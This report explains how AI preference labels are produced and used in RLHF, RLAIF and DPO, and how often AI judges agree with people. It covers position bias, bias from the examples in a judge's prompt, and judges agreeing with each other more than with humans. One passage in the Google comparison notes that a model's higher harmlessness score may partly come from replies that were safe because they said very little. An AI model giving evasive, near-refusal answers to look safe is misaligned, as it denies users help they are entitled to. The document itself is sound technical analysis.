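# How well AI preference labels match human judgment, and what their errors do to trained models

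## From a comparison of two answers to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen one more probable. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, except that another language model, the AI judge, picks the answer. Developers apply both methods late in training, when a model already writes fluent answers but nobody has a formula for a good one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that both people and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

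In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They asked people to pick the better summary in each pair and trained a reward model, which gives any summary a score, to predict those picks. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model (the policy) to write summaries that score highly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make some of the picks. They gave it a written principle and two replies to a provocative prompt, and had it choose the less harmful reply. They trained their reward model on 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. The steps after labelling were the same as in RLHF.

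### One pair of summaries

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of the two methods by researchers at Google, includes an example that is easy to follow through the whole pipeline. A Reddit user has adopted two kittens that caught a parasite in the agency's foster home. The agency had disclaimed liability for vet bills, and the user wants to know whether it still owes them a refund of the adoption fee. The first candidate summary mentions the disclaimer, names the parasite as giardia and includes a question about how to get the fee back. The second states in two short sentences that the kittens have a parasite and the owner wants reimbursement. People could reasonably disagree about which summary is better, because the first covers more of the post but includes the giardia detail, which Lee and colleagues class as a hallucination.

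Write $x$ for the post, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two summaries, and $\succ$ for "is better than, in the labeller's view". In the notation of Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, two probabilities then matter:

$$g(y_1,y_2\mid x)=P_{\text{human}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x),\qquad \tilde g(y_1,y_2\mid x)=P_{\text{AI}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x).$$

Let $g$ be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first summary, and $\tilde g$ the chance that the judge does. In an invented example, $g$ is 0.7 and $\tilde g$ is 0.8. This report is about how wide the gap between them is on real prompts and what happens to it in training.

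The two numbers also come from different kinds of variation, so they need not match. People's 0.7 is below 1 because people disagree with each other and one person may waver, while the judge's 0.8 is below 1 because a single model splits its probability between two possible outputs.

### Getting a probability out of a judge

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate for the next token. The way to obtain $\tilde g$ that takes the least compute is to use these probabilities directly. Lee and colleagues put the post and both summaries into a prompt that ends with "Preferred Summary=" and compare the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". If "1" has probability 0.72, "2" has 0.08, and irrelevant tokens have the rest, rescaling the two to add up to one gives 0.9 for the first summary.

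They then swap the summaries, repeat the prompt, and average the two results, because judges tend to favour the summary in a particular position. Their largest judge, Google's PaLM 2 L, picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so for 56%. If a summary gets 0.9 in the first order and 0.7 in the second, its average is 0.8, which can be used directly as a soft label or rounded to 1 as a hard label. Bai and colleagues also used the probabilities of two lettered options, and they drew one of 16 written principles at random for each comparison.

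When the judge first reasons in writing, the reasoning usually names a winner, so the token that follows is almost certain. Bai and colleagues found that the resulting probabilities were near 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the choice was right.

Another way is to run the judge several times and count its choices, which Xia and colleagues propose when the token probabilities are unavailable. The count gives only a rough estimate: with 16 independent runs and a true $\tilde g$ of 0.8, the standard error is 0.1. The runs also have to differ, so the judge must sample its reasoning with some randomness (a "temperature" above zero), which can make its judgments worse. On the kitten post, the judge chose the first summary at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it chose the second, and wrongly credited it with the giardia detail, which appears only in the first.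 Across their summarisation pairs, Lee and colleagues found that a single deterministic rationale matched the human choice 78.0% of the time. Averaging 16 sampled rationales lowered that to 76.2% at temperature 0.3 and to 72.8% at temperature 1. So more sampling may measure the judge's own probability more precisely while moving it further from people's.

### From labels to a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, gives each answer a single number, its reward $r(x,y)$. The chance of preferring one answer to another then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

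$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Inverting the formula turns a preference probability $p$ into a reward difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.85 for people's 0.7 and 1.39 for the judge's 0.8. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does not change the best policy either.

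The model cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When two groups have opposite tastes, it can only represent a compromise between them.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a score. For a hard label, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimises

$$L_{\text{hard}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

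For a soft label $p$, write $\Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The hard loss is the soft loss with $p$ set to 0 or 1. The derivative of the soft loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, which is zero when the Bradley–Terry probability equals the label. Training on a soft label of 0.8 therefore moves the reward difference toward 1.39. With a hard label, the derivative never reaches zero, so training on that label alone pushes the two scores apart without limit.

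The case against hard labels depends on where the labels come from. If 70 of 100 people choose the first summary, the average of their 100 hard losses equals the soft loss at $p=0.7$, so the data preserve their disagreement. (Where each pair has only one human label, the averaging has to happen across similar pairs.) Rounding the judge's 0.8 to 1 discards its uncertainty, and repeating the rounding can't recover it because the result is 1 every time. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by training on the soft labels.

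### From a reward to a policy

The last step trains the policy $\pi$ to write answers with high reward while staying close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the old one would seldom write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can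 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve this for $r$, substitute the result into the objective, and for each prompt the objective turns into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$.

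For the kittens, this means that training multiplies the odds of writing the first summary rather than the second by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. Say the reference policy is equally likely to write either. With $\beta=1$, the judge's reward difference of 1.39 leads to odds of 4 to 1, the same as the odds in its label, and people's 0.85 leads to 2.3 to 1. Halve $\beta$ and the odds become 16 to 1 and 5.4 to 1. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, in a variant of the objective that also multiplies the reward by $1-\beta$. If rewards keep the scale used here, the exact optimum at that setting would almost never write the second summary, whichever of the two labels it learned from. (A real training run is finite and need not get anywhere near the optimum.)

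Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF instead approaches the solution by trial. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. As training continues, the policy's answers resemble those in the labelled pairs less and less. This distribution shift makes the scores less reliable, and Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". They also tried training without the reward model, having the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 instead.

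Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward. Divide an answer's probability under the best policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm and multiply by $\beta$: that is the answer's reward, up to a term $\beta\log Z(x)$ that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

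$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly on pairs where the policy still ranks the rejected answer higher. In theory, DPO is equivalent to RLHF if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and data is unlimited. Xia and colleagues warn that when preferences are nearly deterministic, DPO may overfit the labels and the KL penalty may have no effect. DPO also doesn't protect the policy from a bad judge's errors, because it trains the policy directly on the labels.

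Human and AI feedback can thus differ in the labels, in the learned reward, or in how much people like the finished policy's answers, and a match in one does not guarantee a match in another. In the kitten pair, for example, the judge and most people choose the same summary, so an agreement rate (the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same answer) would count the pair as a full match, even though the two rewards differ by more than half a unit.

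### Why developers use AI labels

The obvious reason to use AI labels is price. In 2023 Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. The AI figure used GPT-4's prices at the time and included judging each pair in both orders and generating the written reasoning. Lambert's 2026 course slides, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, put an AI label at under one cent and a human one at between 1 and 10 dollars or more. The two estimates describe different tasks, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how prices changed. Lambert attributes the trend to human labour costs staying roughly flat while models keep getting cheaper for the same performance, which is plausible.

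Speed matters nearly as much. According to Lambert's textbook, a typical contract for human preference data delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. A small contract costs around half a million dollars, and buyers can expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. The labels should also be for answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team that changes its model halfway through ends up with labels for the old model's answers. An AI judge can label new answers whenever the team has them.

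Teams without such budgets have few public sources of human preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent releases of human preferences are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. Many new projects therefore use AI feedback or another team's reward model instead of human labels. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert writes that AI judges became good enough for this with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

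Cheap labels don't fix every kind of error, though. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates over RLAIF that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Buying more labels from the same judge averages out the noise but doesn't reduce a bias that every label shares.

Lambert's slides describe AI feedback as having become "the default". He is more guarded about preference labels in his textbook, where he writes that academic studies find AI labels comparable to human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also writes that the exact mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. Lambert is a well-placed practitioner, but his impressions are no substitute for figures from the developers.

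## How often AI judges and people choose the same answer

Published rates of agreement between AI judges and people range from barely above 50% to above 90%. Much of that variation comes from how hard the pairs were to judge and how the researchers handled ties, so a percentage means little without those details.

### GPT-4 and people in 2023

The familiar claim that AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used two sets of human votes. For MT-Bench, they wrote 80 two-turn questions in categories such as writing, maths and coding, collected answers from six models, and paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose between pairs of answers. Each person judged at least 20 questions. The second set was a sample of 3,000 votes from 2,114 internet addresses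 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

Both people and judges could declare a tie. The researchers also ran the judge twice on each pair, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. They then calculated agreement once with a tie as a third possible verdict, and once using only the pairs on which both sides had named a winner. For the first-turn answers on MT-Bench, the results were:

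| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| The majority of people and one person | 81% | 90% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

The 80% claim is based on the right-hand column, which leaves out over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people (484 of 1,343). GPT-4's figures were the same for second-turn answers, but with ties counted, people agreed with each other 67% of the time and with GPT-4 66% of the time.

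Dropping ties also makes weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. On the Chatbot Arena votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, an early Claude model 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties counted, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. The two weaker judges named a consistent winner less often, and the higher figures leave out the pairs where they didn't name one. A developer who wants training labels usually needs verdicts on those pairs too.

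Many of the pairs were easy to judge. Some compared GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chat assistant. Excluding ties, agreement rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. In preference training, both answers usually come from the same model or closely related models, so agreement there is probably closer to 70%.

When people's votes on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Perhaps GPT-4 had caught things they missed, but a fluent argument for either answer might also have swayed some of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because people only saw arguments for the answer they had voted against.

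### The ceiling on agreement

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people doesn't show that it judged better than they do, even though two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A on every pair. Two people chosen at random both pick A with probability 0.64 and both pick B with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

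This judge agrees with people 12 percentage points more often than people agree with each other, but anyone could do the same by guessing which answer most people would pick. A careful reader who chose B after noticing an error in A that most people overlook would agree with only 20% of people.

In general, if a share $g$ of people prefers the first answer, the two rates are

$$\text{two people: } g^2+(1-g)^2,\qquad \text{best possible judge: } \max(g,\,1-g).$$

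A judge's average rate of agreement with individual people cannot exceed the average share of people who choose the most common answer to each question. This ceiling is at least as high as the rate at which two people agree with each other. It applies to any agreement rate with individual people, including the 78% that Lee and colleagues measured on summaries.

On MT-Bench, people agreed with each other 81% of the time, which puts the ceiling, the highest agreement with people that any judge could have reached, at roughly 81% to 89%. The ceiling is 89% if people split about 89 to 11 on every pair. It is 81% if they were unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and other mixtures fall in between. GPT-4's 85% was therefore within about four points of the best possible, give or take the sampling error in a few hundred votes. With ties counted, the same reasoning puts the ceiling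 between 63% and 78%, so GPT-4, at 66%, possibly had more room to improve.

The 90% in the table, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the upper bound, is a little too high because the majority seems to include the vote it is compared with. If people are evenly divided on a pair and three of them vote, the majority matches a randomly chosen one of the three 75% of the time, but no judge could match a fourth person more than half the time.

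In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), AI judges agreed with the annotators' majority vote more than the annotators agreed with each other. The authors warn that the comparison is "not symmetric", because a majority vote averages out individual noise.

How often people agree with each other also depends on the questions and on who compares the answers. *MindTailor* (2026), a project on emotional support, uses MT-Bench's 63% and 81% as its reference point for judges. Those figures come from graduate students comparing answers about maths and coding, so they are a poor guide to how often people agree on which answer is more comforting.

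### Cohen's kappa

Two labellers who ignore the answers will still agree sometimes, and they will agree often if both give one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the agreement rate expected if each labeller assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

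The correction for chance agreement can be large. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four AI judges to rate how well source documents supported each of 2,400 legal answers. Pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time. But 86% of the answers had the label "fully supported", and two judges assigning that label at random at the same rate would agree on about 74% of answers.

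Raw agreement can also hide a difference between judges. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares AI judges with the majority of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the experts on 75.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%, which is practically the same. Their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Working backwards through the formula, chance alone would have given GPT-5 about 56% and Gemini about 64%, so more of Gemini's agreement came from favouring whatever the experts usually favoured. (With only 100 samples, part of the gap may be luck.)

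Kappa depends on how researchers record the choices, so kappas from studies that record them differently are hard to compare. In the 80% example, suppose researchers shuffle the answers so that A appears first half the time, and record whether the first or the second answer won. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is then 0.5, which gives two people a kappa of 0.36 and the judge that always names the majority's choice a kappa of 0.6. If A instead always comes from one model and B from another, and the researchers record which model won, chance agreement rises to 0.68 for two people and 0.8 for the judge. Both kappas fall to zero, even though the choices are the same.

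### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Agreement tends to be high when the judge has an explicit standard to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and an AI judge decided whether a model's reply broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of decisions (kappa 0.71), close to the 88.9% (kappa 0.76) that annotators reached with each other. These were yes-or-no decisions about single replies, whereas a preference label requires an overall comparison of two.

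Agreement is mostly lower on open-ended comparisons. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature, the best automated judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the votes. For *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, spending over an hour on each comparison. A grading model trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. Agreement was even lower on taste in writing, where 14 language models tested in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) matched human preferences only 53.9% of the time on average, not far above guessing.

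*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that judges agreed with human experts between 66% and 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%, so the first two results may not mean that judges fail in all expert subjects. Agreement may be higher here because many clinical questions, unlike a choice between two essays, have a standard to check against, but the review covers too wide a mix of tasks to settle that.

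Newer judges can also do better than these figures suggest. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports that an adjustment raised the kappa between GPT-5.4 and the majority of human reviewers from 0.40 to 0.48, and that GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. The paper's ceiling is the kappa of 0.724 between individual reviewers, which would put GPT-5.5 at 82% of what is achievable. This overstates how close GPT-5.5 comes to the limit, because a judge could in principle match the majority on every item.

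#### Close pairs

Like GPT-4, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with people less often on close pairs. In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), Gemini scored answers to scientific questions, and people compared the same answers without knowing which system had written them. When Gemini's two scores were within 2 points, it agreed with 11 of the 22 people who named a winner. It agreed with 9 of 10 when the gap was 2 to 4 points, and with all 29 when the gap was larger. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is the same as on MT-Bench.

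In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired responses that contained the same answer and the same advertisement and differed only in where the advertisement appeared. Eight AI judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each pair in both orders. Even the most stable judges reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the order of the responses changed.

The human votes suggest that people have real preferences even between such similar texts. When Ai and colleagues split the votes in half at random, the two halves gave nearly the same scores for the four positions (a reliability of about 0.97). They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on some of the votes, and it predicted the rest better than any of the eight large judges. So people's preference was consistent enough for a model to learn, but the large judges had not learned it from their general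 training.

#### Languages other than English

In the broadest recent test, *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Annotators with native or near-native fluency marked which answer was better, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best of twelve AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the annotator 68.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common human label would have scored 66.0%.

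A rule that mostly outputs "tie" on safety does very well because people called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie. The judges kept picking winners, but nine of the twelve beat the rule on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight. Still, three judges, including GPT-4o mini, matched people on only 6% of the safety comparisons in Yoruba because they almost never called a tie. A label format without ties would hide this failure and produce confident labels on pairs where the annotator saw no difference.

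The judges did best in Hindi, where the median score on the equal-weight measure was 56.2, against 35.4 to 44.5 in the other six languages. One likely reason is that the Hindi annotators, like the judges, seldom called ties. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to language alone, since the English part has extra tasks and answers from older models. Each pair has a label from only one annotator, so there is no way to tell from these labels how often two speakers of the same language would have agreed.

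Smaller studies don't show a steady decline outside English either. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 90% of the time on which of two Romanian answers was more relevant. In *NormasTCU* (2026), where people and models graded the relevance of documents in Brazilian Portuguese, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.60 for most pairs of a model and a person, and between 0.55 and 0.73 for pairs of people. Developers can't assume that a judge will agree with people as closely in another language as it does in English, but the evidence doesn't establish how much agreement drops.

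#### Judges that agree with each other

Taking a vote among several judges corrects individual mistakes only if the judges make different ones. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave another. In over half of these cases, the annotator saw a tie while the judges all chose the same winner. A majority vote among the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

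*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports the same pattern in human-rights law, where three AI judges agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did. A developer who checked one AI judge against another would trust both too much.

An AI judge's written reasons do little to show when it disagrees with people. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' reasons without seeing the two answers, and found that the reasons made a coherent case for the judge's choice whether or not people agreed with it. Where the judge had disagreed with the annotator, readers could still tell which verdict the judge had reached 87% of the time, and they found support for the annotator's verdict only 2% of the time.

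### The majority, the spread, and whose opinion counts

In the example where 80% of people prefer A, a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. A judge that picks A with 80% probability agrees only 68% of the time, but it reproduces people's preference probability exactly. Choosing a judge by agreement rate therefore favors the one that always picks A, even though training on its choices loses the split in opinion, just as rounding a soft label does.

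A soft label of 0.8 for answer A preserves the 80/20 split between the two answers, but the agreement rate counts it simply as a choice of A. The rate is the same whether the judge outputs 0.8 or 0.99, so checking the probabilities requires a separate calibration test.

Models show some sensitivity to human disagreement. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer that a question was hard to decide, and they were less certain on questions where the three human annotators had split. This is encouraging, but it is a much weaker property than correctly estimating the proportion of people who would choose each answer.

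*JudgeProfile* (2026) reports how often pairs of human raters agreed on 23 cases. They chose the same overall winner in 246 of 396 comparisons (62%), but agreed on which answer had more of a single attribute in 1,003 of 1,087 (92%). Neither figure is typical, because the researchers had selected 21 of the cases for disagreement. Still, the raters mostly saw the same differences between the answers but gave them different importance. An overall label therefore reflects one person's priorities as well as their observations, and a judge with other priorities will be counted as making errors even if it has read both answers correctly.

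People may sometimes have no shared preference for an AI judge to match. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) asked people to rank four replies by how well they suited a described persona. On the 20 instances where raters could be compared, they chose the same winner 33% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choices. According to the paper, a judge that disagrees with one of these raters is not necessarily wrong.

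Agreement also depends on which people supply the labels. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people rated emotional-support replies on three qualities named Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. For Soothe, the two experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.80, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The AI judge Qwen 3.8 Max agreed more closely with the average expert rating (0.67) than the average lay rating did (0.53). Whether a developer welcomes that may depend on whether the product should please its users or follow professional opinion, and "agreement with humans" can mean agreement with either group.

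The experts agreed with each other much less on Endorse, with a kappa of 0.40, while Qwen's agreement with their average was 0.63. Averaging removes individual noise, as in the drug-discovery study, and the authors caution against concluding that the judge outperformed the experts.

Even expert labels can be unreliable measures of quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to compare the results. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, but pooling the comparisons for each task produced a ranking close to the intended one (average rank correlation 0.908). If the prompts really produced the intended differences, a judge that always agreed with one lawyer would be wrong about a third of the time, and a more accurate judge would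 agree with that lawyer less often.

### How examples in the prompt change a judge

A judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions, in which developers often include a few worked examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested what happens when most of those examples have the same verdict. One model answered questions about short videos, and a second, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt.

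They checked the judge on 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the cases where they disagreed. This human consensus accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA ones. The judge's acceptance rates were:

| Verdicts in the four examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One accept, three reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
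| Two of each (two sets of examples) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three accept, one reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Mostly accepting examples raised the judge's acceptance rate 29.5 and 19.5 points above the consensus, but mostly rejecting examples did not lower it. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7 when given mostly accepting examples, compared with 33 and 30 when given mostly rejecting ones.

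Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepting examples strengthen that tendency, while rejecting examples must first overcome it. They didn't record the probabilities that would test this. Their own table offers it little support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of the four cases. The asymmetry also rests on a single set of examples in each direction, and the accepting set contained a different mix of question types. They give reasons to doubt that the mix explains a jump this large after accepting examples, and I see no strong reason to disbelieve the jump. But one set of rejecting examples isn't enough to establish that such examples don't cause a drop.

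The overall agreement rate would not have revealed the problem. On NExT-QA, the judge matched the human consensus on 63.5% of answers when given mostly accepting examples, and on 59% and 65.5% with the two balanced sets. It made about as many errors in each case, but their direction changed almost completely. The acceptance rate alone can also mislead, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did, but often different ones.

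The experiment tested one small judge on accept-or-reject verdicts, not on comparisons, which have no "accept" label to favour. The nearest equivalent for comparisons would be a set of examples in which the first answer usually wins. Judging each pair in both orders should cancel much of its effect.

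## Google's comparison of AI and human feedback on summaries and dialogue

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested whether people like models trained on AI labels as much as models trained on human labels, which an agreement rate doesn't measure. They trained models on each kind of label for the same pairs of answers, then asked people which models' answers were better. People liked the two kinds of model about equally, and later surveys rely heavily on this result when they describe AI feedback as a substitute for human feedback.

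### The same answers with two sets of labels

For summaries, the researchers used 92,000 pairs that Stiennon and colleagues collected at OpenAI for their 2020 paper. For dialogue, they used two datasets from the AI company Anthropic, each with more than 40,000 pairs of replies. In one, people had chosen the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other the less harmful one. PaLM 2 L relabelled all the training pairs. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on the AI labels.

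All the policies and reward models were trained from PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model than the judge. For summaries, Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned it on summaries of Reddit posts. For dialogue, they used a version that already followed general instructions. They started reinforcement learning from these two models and also used them as baselines in the comparisons. The reinforcement learning procedure was the same for AI and human feedback.

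Human raters then judged answers from several policies to about 2,000 prompts. Three people rated each set of answers, for a total of about 18,000 ratings of single answers. For summaries and helpful dialogue, raters ranked the answers from best to worst without ties. Their rankings agreed moderately well, with a Kendall's W of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings. For harmlessness, they judged each reply separately as harmful or harmless, because many replies were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

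### What people preferred

The table gives the share of comparisons that the first policy won, with and without a correction for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

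Before the correction, neither the head-to-head results nor the gaps between the two methods' win rates over the baseline were statistically significant. Raters also preferred both methods' summaries to the ones in the original Reddit data, choosing those trained with AI feedback 79% of the time and those trained with human feedback 80% of the time.

On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of replies from the model trained with AI feedback to be harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline. The lead over human feedback was statistically significant. But a model that refused every request would score close to 100% on this measure. Lee and colleagues don't report a score for how helpful the harmless replies were, so part of the 12-point lead may come from replies that were safe because they said very little.

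People liked the two policies' summaries about equally, but the policies made different mistakes. When the researchers read the summaries, they found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as a Reddit user's age. The one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that the user had not asked. In a blind comparison of 70 examples, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, though with so few examples they could have detected only a large one. In one example from the paper, a user bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000, and the policy trained on AI labels gave the computer's price as 7,000.

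#### The correction for length

Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline. Summaries averaged 164 characters with AI feedback, 161 with human feedback, and 132 for the baseline. To estimate how much length affected the results, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries wins from the ratio of their lengths. The corrected figures are the regression's predictions for summaries of equal length.

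Correcting for length removes more than half of each method's lead over the baseline on summaries but barely changes the dialogue results. The corrected figures aren't obviously fairer, since people may prefer a longer summary because it can cover more of the post.

The length correction is also unstable. In a separate experiment, people preferred human feedback to the baseline 74% of the time, close to the 73% above, but the corrected figure was 67% rather than 61%. Because the corrected figure can vary this much, the 47% in the head-to-head comparison is weak evidence that people prefer human feedback at equal length.

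### Less accurate reward models, equally liked policies

The human-trained reward models were better at predicting human choices. Lee and colleagues tested all of them on human-labelled pairs that they had kept out of training:

| Reward model trained on | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

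On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI feedback was 8 percentage points less accurate than the one trained on human feedback, but people liked the resulting policies equally. On harmless dialogue, the AI-trained reward model was also less accurate, but its policy scored better.

Part of the explanation is probably that the test favoured the human-trained reward models. As Lee and colleagues point out, the test labels came from the same source as those models' training labels. A reward model can learn the habits of a particular group of annotators, which raises its accuracy on more labels from that group. Different people presumably compared the finished policies, so having learned those habits would have helped less there.

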